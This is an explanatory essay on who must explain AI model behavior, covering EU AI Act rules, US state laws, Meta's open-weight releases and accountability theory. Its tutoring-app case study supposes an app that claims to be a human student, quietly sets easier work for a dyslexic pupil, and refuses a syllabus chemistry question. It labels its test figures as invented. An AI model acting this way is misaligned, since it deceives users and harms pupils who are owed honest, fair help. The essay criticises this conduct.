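Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a much larger model, but the guidelines don't count the compute used to train that model. They do count compute used to generate private training data, which outsiders can't easily estimate. Even so, Muse Glimmer probably qualifies, in which case the Act doesn't require Meta to tell anyone about the usage policy it released with the weights.

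Mistral Medium 3.5 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its revenue condition excludes large companies. The Commission's examples cover user thresholds, not revenue thresholds, but under the guidelines a license must let anyone use the model freely. Mistral would therefore have to prepare the documents, including an entry for acceptable use policies. Since its usage policy excludes open models, it could truthfully write in that entry that no policy applies to the downloaded weights.

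#### Safety restrictions have to be proportionate

The guidelines are stricter about use restrictions than the rest of the Act. A developer can forbid dangerous uses and keep the exemption only if the restriction is proportionate to the risk. If the AI Office questions a ban, the developer would have to identify a risk and show that the ban is proportionate to it, much as *State Farm* requires an agency to link facts to a rule. The developer could explain this privately, and a developer that doesn't want the exemption doesn't have to explain it at all.

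DeepSeek's old ban on certain fully automated decisions would have a good chance of passing, since it protects people's legal rights and leaves most other uses alone. A license that copied Llama 4's ban on all nuclear applications would be harder to defend, because that ban also covers harmless uses. Llama 4's license would fail anyway because of its limit on monthly users.

The guidelines aren't entirely consistent about this. In one paragraph, the Commission says a license should not restrict use except through terms on credit and sharing, but a few paragraphs later it accepts safety restrictions. The guidelines also aren't binding. They describe how the Commission plans to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

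### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

Suppose Northmere trained Tarn, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens. The software firm then fine-tunes Tarn on 5,000 letters of 600 tokens each, going through them three times.

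| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's original training | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of that | 9 × 10²³ |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 6 × 30 billion × 9 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The firm is more than half a million times below the threshold. It would need about 2.8 billion letters to reach it.

If the firm doesn't know how much compute Northmere used and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 27 times lower than the real threshold for Tarn, so a fine-tuner could become a provider after using less compute, only because the developer hadn't published enough information. The firm in this example would still be about 20,000 times below the fixed threshold.

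A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the fine-tuner also takes on the additional duties for such models.

The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the threshold "primarily forward-looking". It has a reasonable case for a high threshold, because thousands of small firms and hobbyists adapt open models and most of them couldn't produce regulatory documentation for each version. Expressing the threshold as a ratio also treats large and small models alike, because a model with more parameters takes more compute to train on the same data.

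But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Perplexity greatly changed R1's political answers, probably with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train R1. A fine-tuner could remove a model's refusals with similarly little. The guidelines would allow the Commission to treat a change like that as significant if it raised systemic risk, however little compute it used. A change in how a model responds to tenants about rent wouldn't affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so these rules wouldn't require the firm to provide any documents for it.

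### What must deployers tell people in the EU?

The Act also covers AI *systems*, the finished products that contain models. Since August 2, 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the software firm sells the association a finished chatbot, this duty falls on the firm. Deployers also have duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'") gives the example of a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and must put up a notice telling them so (高, 2026).

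The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems wouldn't apply here. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems or those that interact directly with people. The Act therefore entitles the tenant to know that she is talking to software, but not why it gave her a telephone number.

#### The right to an explanation

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, says people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly, for instance when applying for a job or a public benefit. The law deals with this problem only for *high-risk* systems, which include certain tools for hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring.

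A deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and if they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers most Annex III systems but not those for critical infrastructure.

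People can't rely on most of this yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and because companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. These dates apply to both deployers and providers.

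The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, delays the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it depends on the high-risk classification, which isn't yet in force, so a request for an explanation today would probably fail.

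The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2, 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. A private company that installs a system in 2027 and never changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act.

#### Would the neighbor get one?

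The neighbor with the leak may not qualify even after 2027. Annex III includes systems that public authorities, or organizations acting for them, use to decide who receives essential public assistance, but it doesn't list repair queues or housing in general. If the association runs its homes on behalf of a city, he could argue that repairs are part of an essential public service. If the association is a private landlord, the queue is probably outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* note an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

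For now, he may have a better claim under the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The rule might not apply if a clerk really reviewed the queue.

If he did get an explanation, the association might tell him that Tarn had ranked his report from a clerk's two-line note, that the note didn't mention water near the electrics, and that plumbers visited homes in the order of the ranking. He could use that to dispute the result. But the association wouldn't have to explain why anyone thought it sensible for a model to rank short notes low.

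National authorities will enforce most of the deployers' duties, and many of those authorities were slow to prepare. 高 cites a European Parliament briefing that found that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their official contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### What do American states require?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. As Chae and colleagues note, its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law would apply to Northmere only if it used about 37 times as much compute as it did for Tarn.

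A developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report covers the model's languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks. The law also applies when a developer lets others copy or modify a model, so open-weight models are not exempt.

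SB 53 requires developers to describe use restrictions but not to give reasons for them. Its risk disclosures concern events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that gave thousands of tenants the wrong notice period could do a lot of harm and still fall far below those thresholds.

Another California law, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law has no compute threshold and can apply to a company that materially changes a system by fine-tuning it. If the software firm offered its version of Tarn to Californians, it might have to publish a description of the landlords' letters it used for training, although the EU's rules for model providers would require nothing from it.

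#### State duties on deployers

In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known American law on explaining AI decisions. The original version required deployers to tell people before using AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. If a decision went against someone, the deployer had to give its principal reasons, describe how AI had contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and businesses kept pressing them to rewrite it. The 2024 text therefore shows what such a duty could contain, but it may not describe what Colorado's deployers must do now.

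California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions with a compliance date of January 1, 2027. They cover businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including whether to provide or deny housing. A person will be able to ask about the software's logic and how the business used its output. The rules generally don't cover nonprofits, which would leave out many housing associations, and a slow repair may not count as a denial of housing.

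Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal to notify workers. A rejected applicant therefore learns that AI was involved, but not what result it produced or why.

### Which behavior choices does nobody have to explain?

| Duty | Nearest legal requirement | Who receives the information? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
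| Disclose a risk | SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk | The public | Yes |
| Describe a model | The EU's documents for companies that build on it | Those companies | Yes, unless the model is exempt |
| Explain a decision | The EU's Article 86 | The person affected | Not in practice |
| Justify a behavior rule | The design rationale in the EU's technical documents | The AI Office, if it asks | Yes, unless the model is exempt |

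In a few cases, lawmakers have themselves decided how AI systems should behave and given their reasons. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as refusal training, filters and usage restrictions. They say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

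The regulation's stated reason for the ban is to protect people's dignity and privacy. For intimate images, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, to address concerns about freedom of expression. A provider that trains its model to refuse these requests can cite those reasons.

For most everyday behavior, there is no such text. None of these laws requires a public explanation of:

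- which lawful questions a model refuses or answers only in part;
- how readily it agrees with users or contradicts them;
- how it handles disputed political subjects;
- when it sends people to a professional instead of answering;
- which subjects a deployer's system prompt forbids;
- when a filter replaces the model's answer with another one.

Northmere doesn't have to tell the tenant why Tarn recommends advisers, and the software firm doesn't have to tell her what Tarn learned from the landlords' letters. The association must make sure she isn't misled into thinking a person is answering, but only if it counts as the chatbot's provider. It doesn't have to tell her that its prompt forbids the chatbot to discuss withholding rent.

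## Who owes reasons once a deployer has set the behavior?

Each organization in the chain should explain the behavior it controlled, and affected people should be able to direct their questions to the deployer. There are three serious alternatives to this view: the developer owes all the reasons, the deployer owes all of them, or private companies owe nobody reasons as long as people can go elsewhere.

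The *State Farm* tests cover what a reason must contain, but not who can demand one. In *The Right to Justification* (2012 in English), the German philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic moral right to reasons for the rules and arrangements they live under. The reasons must be *reciprocal*, so nobody may claim a privilege they would deny to others or assume that everyone shares their interests and values. They must also be *general*, meaning that everyone affected could share them and nobody may ignore one group's objections.

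On this view, the neighbor with the leak has a claim because Tarn's ranking delayed his repair, even though he never accepted any terms. The housing association couldn't satisfy him by saying that the ranking saves its clerks time, since that appeals only to its own interests. It would have to add a reason he could also accept, for example that the most dangerous leaks now get a plumber sooner. Forst is mainly concerned with political and social power, so the theory hardly gives anyone a right to reasons for a chatbot's greeting, though a landlord's decisions about repairs are much closer to its subject.

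Forst's argument establishes that somebody owes the neighbor reasons, but not which company.

### The developer built the defaults

The best argument for making the developer explain Tarn's behavior is that nobody else can. Northmere chose which of Tarn's replies to reward, and only Northmere knows what it tried first and rejected. One published explanation would serve every company that uses Tarn. Northmere's defaults also remain wherever nobody downstream changes them, and it released the weights knowing it couldn't take them back.

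Developers sometimes accept part of this. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each AI company is responsible for ensuring its own technology is safe. He was responding to calls for a coordinated slowdown, not discussing whether companies owe explanations. But a company that wants to make safety decisions by itself has weak grounds for refusing to explain them.

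The main objection is that a developer can't explain decisions it didn't make. DeepSeek can't account for what R1 1776 says about Taiwan, because Perplexity trained those answers. A broad duty could also discourage small developers. A university group would probably stop releasing models if it had to justify everything they might do in anybody's product. A duty to explain only the behavior the group deliberately trained would be much easier to meet, since it presumably had a reason for training that behavior.

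### The deployer made the last choice

The housing association should explain Tarn's behavior to the tenant, just as it would have to answer for a plumber it hired who flooded a kitchen, rather than send the tenant to the plumber's training college. The tenant knows the association's name and has probably never heard of Northmere, Tarn's developer. The association chose Tarn, wrote the system prompt, and could have had a clerk handle the help page instead. It also knows things Northmere can't, such as how many of its tenants have no other source of advice.

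Meta leans toward this position in the Muse Glimmer card, where it recommends that companies deploy the model only "as part of an overall AI system", with whatever extra guardrails their use requires. The deployer then makes the final decisions about the finished product and does most of the work of making it safe.

However, the deployer may not know the reasons. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) warns hardware makers that Apache 2.0 comes with no support commitment and "nobody to call when a shipping agent misbehaves". A housing association would also have nobody to call, and it has fewer engineers than a hardware maker. If the tenant asks why Tarn keeps recommending advisers, the association can only guess.

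One reply is that the association shouldn't use a model whose behavior it can't explain. This is somewhat persuasive for ranking repairs, where a mistake can leave a family without heating. But developers publish so few reasons that applying this rule strictly would rule out nearly every open-weight model for serious work or, more likely, lead deployers to make reasons up.

The association can honestly explain why it *relied* on the default without knowing Northmere's motives. It might say that it tried 200 real questions from tenants, that a housing lawyer checked the answers, and that referrals to an adviser caused fewer problems than the alternatives.

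### Dividing the duty among many hands

Governments faced this difficulty long before AI companies did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result.

Thompson would ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known. Thompson rejects holding the most senior official responsible for everything, because that person may have had little control over what happened. Thompson also rejects blaming the whole organization, because that lets its members avoid answering for what they did.

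These criteria are about blame, and a company can owe an explanation even for a decision that was right. They are still a sensible way to divide the job of explaining. Northmere explains the defaults it trained, the software firm explains its choice of landlords' letters, and the association explains its prompt, its filter and its decision to use Tarn at all. The host has little to explain unless it changes the model or adds its own filters.

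Thompson also doubts the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. Meta similarly argues that Muse Glimmer adds little risk because stronger open-weight models exist. That may be true, but it wouldn't be an answer to a tenant who asked why Muse Glimmer refused her question, because another developer's model might have answered it.

If the duty is divided, each company can explain its own choice, but nobody explains how Tarn's short answers and the association's ban on legal topics combined to leave out the emergency repair number. The tenant might also have to write to four companies to learn why she got one bad answer.

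Both problems get smaller if the deployer must answer for the finished product, including effects that arise only in combination, and must collect reasons from the companies above it. The association can use contracts to require reasons from the software firm and the host, but it has no such contract with Northmere and can only read what Northmere has published. So the arrangement works only if developers publish their reasons along with the weights, before any tenant has complained.

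### Can people simply go elsewhere?

A defender of free markets could reject all of this. Northmere gave away a file, the association offers a free help page, and nobody has to use either. Restaurants don't justify their menus, because customers who dislike them can eat somewhere else. Customers can also punish bad behavior by switching to a competitor, without anyone having to explain it in writing. This seems right for an app that suggests recipes, where a duty to give reasons would mostly produce paperwork.

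The argument depends on people being able to leave, which requires that they know a model is involved, have an alternative that behaves differently, and can reasonably switch to it. The neighbor doesn't know that Tarn ranked his leak. The tenant can't reasonably move house over a chatbot, and if she did, her next landlord's help page might also run on Tarn.

Even when some people can leave, those who stay may be worse off. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so fewer people remain to complain. One of his examples was parents who move their children from public to private schools. Tenants with a lawyer in the family would likewise stop using the help page early, and the association would hear less about its mistakes.

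People also need information before they can decide to leave. A tenant who doesn't know that the association has forbidden its chatbot to discuss withholding rent may think she has received a complete answer. So even the free-market position supports a duty to *describe* such behavior, though not a duty to justify it.

### Is it fairer to let many parties choose?

Developers' strongest defense is that people disagree about how a model should behave, and that letting thousands of deployers decide is fairer than letting one company decide for everyone. If so, a developer might owe reasons only for leaving the decision to deployers.

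In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argues that people should decide for themselves what makes the best life because democracy and economics have produced "no single objective answer." He says any single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would have to favor some people's values over others', so he wants to spread the technology widely and let competing interests check each other. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would become fairer.

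Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him personally more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. Meta also has a business interest in this view. Patience points out that publishing weights costs Meta little revenue, since it earns its money from advertising while its rivals sell access to their models. But some people with no wish to help Meta also accept the argument. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's surveillance-based business, "unfortunately" agreed with Zuckerberg about defending open source and decentralization.

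#### A reason for the release

The letter does fairly well on the tests from *State Farm* as a justification for releasing weights. It has a clear purpose, to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. It compares openness with laboratories keeping powerful models to themselves, and replies to objections about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is weakest on facts. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* found that it cites no study, survey or dataset. PPC Land also notes that the letter's examples compare one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, and omit the case where access is broad but unequal. For example, a landlord and a tenant could both have an AI lawyer, but the landlord's specially trained model would be better than the tenant's free chatbot.

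The letter does much less to justify the defaults. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within "important legal and safety boundaries" that the letter doesn't specify. Its example of a company imposing its values is another developer's model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. The complaint is fair, but Meta also had to decide what Muse Glimmer refuses and how much private information it shares, and letting deployers change those choices doesn't explain why Meta made them.

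Other parts of the letter assume that a developer's values stay in its models. Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories "whose models have different values" so that they can check each other. The letter also argues that America and its allies must ensure that the leading systems "encode our values", and that the best way to do this is to distribute those systems widely. That plan works only if deployers keep those values in the models.

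Zuckerberg could reply that the values he means are individual empowerment and democratic principles, which leave people free to choose. That removes the outright contradiction, but Meta still has to turn those principles into training examples, and people who share them can disagree about whether a model should tell a tenant how to withhold rent.

#### Who gets the choice?

Letting many parties choose is fairer to the people affected only if those people are among them. In the letter, the person who directs the agent is also the person it serves, but in the tenant's story, the association directs the model and the tenant lives with the result. Patience similarly argues that releasing weights and giving billions of people a personal agent are largely separate strategies, because someone who downloads a 30-billion-parameter model isn't acting as an ordinary WhatsApp user.

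Open weights can still benefit people affected by a deployer's choices. Muse Glimmer fits on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a tenant with such a computer could run her own copy, ask it about rent, and have it draft a complaint that her landlord wouldn't see until she sent it. Her neighbor could do the same but would still have no influence over the repair queue.

The decision can also be shared in ways that don't go through deployers. Legislatures could set some rules, or developers could ask the public, as Anthropic did when it surveyed Americans about model behavior. The technology newsletter Platformer called it "striking how little room Meta's AI populism leaves for the actual voting public".

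### What can Meta's directors decide?

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* ends with Zuckerberg's one concession about the company's own power. Meta gives its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for new models and to review each release against those criteria. Zuckerberg says that having one person as the "sole decision-maker" on superintelligence would be in nobody's interest.

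These powers concern whether Meta may release a model. They could affect defaults indirectly, because the directors might approve a criterion such as a maximum rate of compliance with dangerous requests, and Meta would then have to train its models to meet it. But the letter doesn't give the directors authority over licenses, use policies, the tone of a model's answers, or anything a deployer does later. It also doesn't commit Meta to publishing the criteria or the reviews. PPC Land lists the publication of each as something outsiders can check for.

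It also isn't clear whether the directors can stop a release, because reviewing a model against criteria could mean blocking it beforehand or writing a report afterward. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, describes a new independent board committee that will audit releases, and thinks the real test will come when commercial pressure to release a model is highest.

Heath adds that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him determine who sits on the board. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), filed in October, reports that holding companies named after Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, held about 56.1% of the votes and approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent, without needing anyone else's vote. A special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change, so the directors do have a role, but they couldn't count on keeping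 that role if they seriously disagreed with Zuckerberg.

The Oversight Board, a separate body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, does give the public reasons. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board says it brought reasoning to decisions Meta had long made with "little or no public-facing rationale". The directors' new powers come with no such duty to explain. A tenant who disliked one of Muse Glimmer's defaults would have nobody at Meta to appeal to.

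### Is releasing weights a form of delegation?

Under American constitutional law, Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if the statute gives the agency an *intelligible principle* to follow. The Supreme Court used that phrase in 1928 and has applied the test leniently, finding that a statute lacked one only twice, both times in 1935.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) involved two successive delegations. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to support affordable phone and internet service for groups such as rural residents, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay for this through a fund. The FCC has a private nonprofit estimate the fund's costs each quarter, and those estimates help determine what the telephone companies pay. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its taxing power and that the FCC had then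 passed it to a private body.

The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Congress had made clear both the general policy the FCC must pursue and the limits of its authority. The private company could only advise, because the FCC sets the rules the company follows and can reject or change its estimates. The agency has to keep final authority but doesn't have to use it very actively, since under its rules the figures take effect if it does nothing for 14 days.

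An open-weight release looks weak by both standards. The MIT license states no aim or limit. Llama 4's policy limits what people may do but gives deployers almost no guidance on how a model should treat the people it answers. No developer keeps final authority over a downloaded copy. Northmere can't reject the association's system prompt and will probably never see it. A company that hosts its own model is in a position more like the FCC's.

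The analogy fails, however, because Northmere had no authority over tenants to delegate. Congress can delegate power because the Constitution gives it power, and the doctrine exists partly so that voters can hold legislators responsible for the laws. The association controlled its own help page before it had heard of Tarn, so it isn't using power it got from Northmere. Northmere supplied a tool with default behaviors, which is closer to selling a product than to delegating a decision.

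Delegation law still helps with the narrower question of what Northmere can claim afterward. If Northmere keeps no authority over how people use Tarn, it can't later reassure the public that it supervises them. It also can't rely on correcting a badly explained default once the weights are out, whereas the FCC can change next quarter's estimate. The explanation a developer publishes at release therefore matters more for open weights than for a hosted model.

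### A tutoring app

It is easier to judge how to divide the duty in a single case. Suppose a fine-tuner trains Tarn on 40,000 transcripts of lessons by human tutors. A tutoring company builds the fine-tuned model into an app, and a school gives the app to all its pupils, including Ines, who is 14 and has dyslexia. Because the school chose the app, Ines can't easily switch to another.

(The company might have used Muse Glimmer instead. Zuckerberg's letter promises everyone a personal tutor with "a PhD in every subject", but in the card Meta says that people under 18 are not the intended users of this model. It doesn't explain the age limit.)

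The app causes Ines four problems over a term. It refuses to explain why the ammonium nitrate in Beirut's port exploded in 2020, which she needs for a chemistry assignment. It won't discuss contraception, which is in her biology textbook. It calls itself Maya, and when she asks, it says it is a university student. It also gives her easier exercises than her classmates get, which she doesn't notice.

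Because Tarn's weights are open, the tutoring company can trace these behaviors in a way it couldn't with most hosted models. It runs the same test on the original Tarn, the fine-tuned model without the system prompt, and the finished app. The company repeats each test 100 times because a model's answers vary. To test the exercises, it sends 100 pairs of requests that differ only in spelling and counts how often the misspelled request gets easier exercises. All the results here are invented.

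| Behavior | Original Tarn | Fine-tuned model | Finished app | Who owes the main reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the question about the explosion | 93 | 91 | 94 | Northmere |
| Won't discuss contraception | 2 | 1 | 100 | The tutoring company |
| Claims to be human | 0 | 0 | 97 | The tutoring company |
| Sets easier work after spelling mistakes | 8 | 41 | 43 | The fine-tuner |

The test shows where a behavior first appears, which is usually good evidence of who introduced it. But it can mislead when two layers together produce the behavior. For instance, if the fine-tuning had made Tarn more willing to play characters, the claim to be human might still appear only in the finished app.

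**The inherited refusal.** Northmere should explain why Tarn refuses questions about explosives, including what went wrong when it tried a narrower rule and how it weighed the harm to chemistry students. The tutoring company should explain why it sold a chemistry tutor that refuses part of the syllabus. It could have tested Tarn on a textbook or asked the fine-tuner to train it on school chemistry. If Northmere has published no explanation, the tutoring company should tell Ines that it doesn't know the reason and send her to a teacher.

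**The barred topic.** The tutoring company wrote this rule, so neither Northmere nor the fine-tuner has to explain it. Suppose the company's real reason was that two schools threatened to cancel their contracts. That reason fails Forst's test of reciprocity because Ines has no stake in those contracts. She might be able to accept the rule if her school wants a trained teacher to cover the topic. In that case, the school shares the duty to explain, and the company should consider letting each school decide whether to bar the topic. Meanwhile, the app should tell Ines that the topic is off limits instead of changing the subject.

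**The human persona.** The company might have evidence that pupils practice 15% longer when they think Maya is a person. But it can't give Ines this reason without revealing that Maya isn't one, which would defeat the persona's purpose. A justification that depends on the affected person not hearing it fails Forst's test, so the company should stop claiming that Maya is a person, though it could keep the name and friendly tone. The EU duty to let people know they are dealing with AI also supports this change. Northmere owes an explanation for the smaller choice to let a system prompt override Tarn's training to say that it is an AI.

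Tarn gives easier work to pupils who misspell words, an unintended side effect of its fine-tuning. In the training transcripts, tutors had set easier exercises for younger children, who also made more spelling mistakes, and the model learned to associate misspellings with easier exercises. No one can give a purpose for this behavior, but the fine-tuner can explain why it chose those transcripts and what it tested afterward. On Thompson's account, the fine-tuner's ignorance excuses it only if a careful firm would also have missed the problem. Dyslexia is common enough that a firm training a tutor should probably have checked for it.

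Ines can't ask about the exercises because she doesn't know that her classmates get harder ones. The tutoring company therefore has to look for such differences itself, tell the school what it finds, and correct her exercises. If it sees the results and leaves the model as it is, it has chosen to give her easier work and has to justify that like any other rule it sets.
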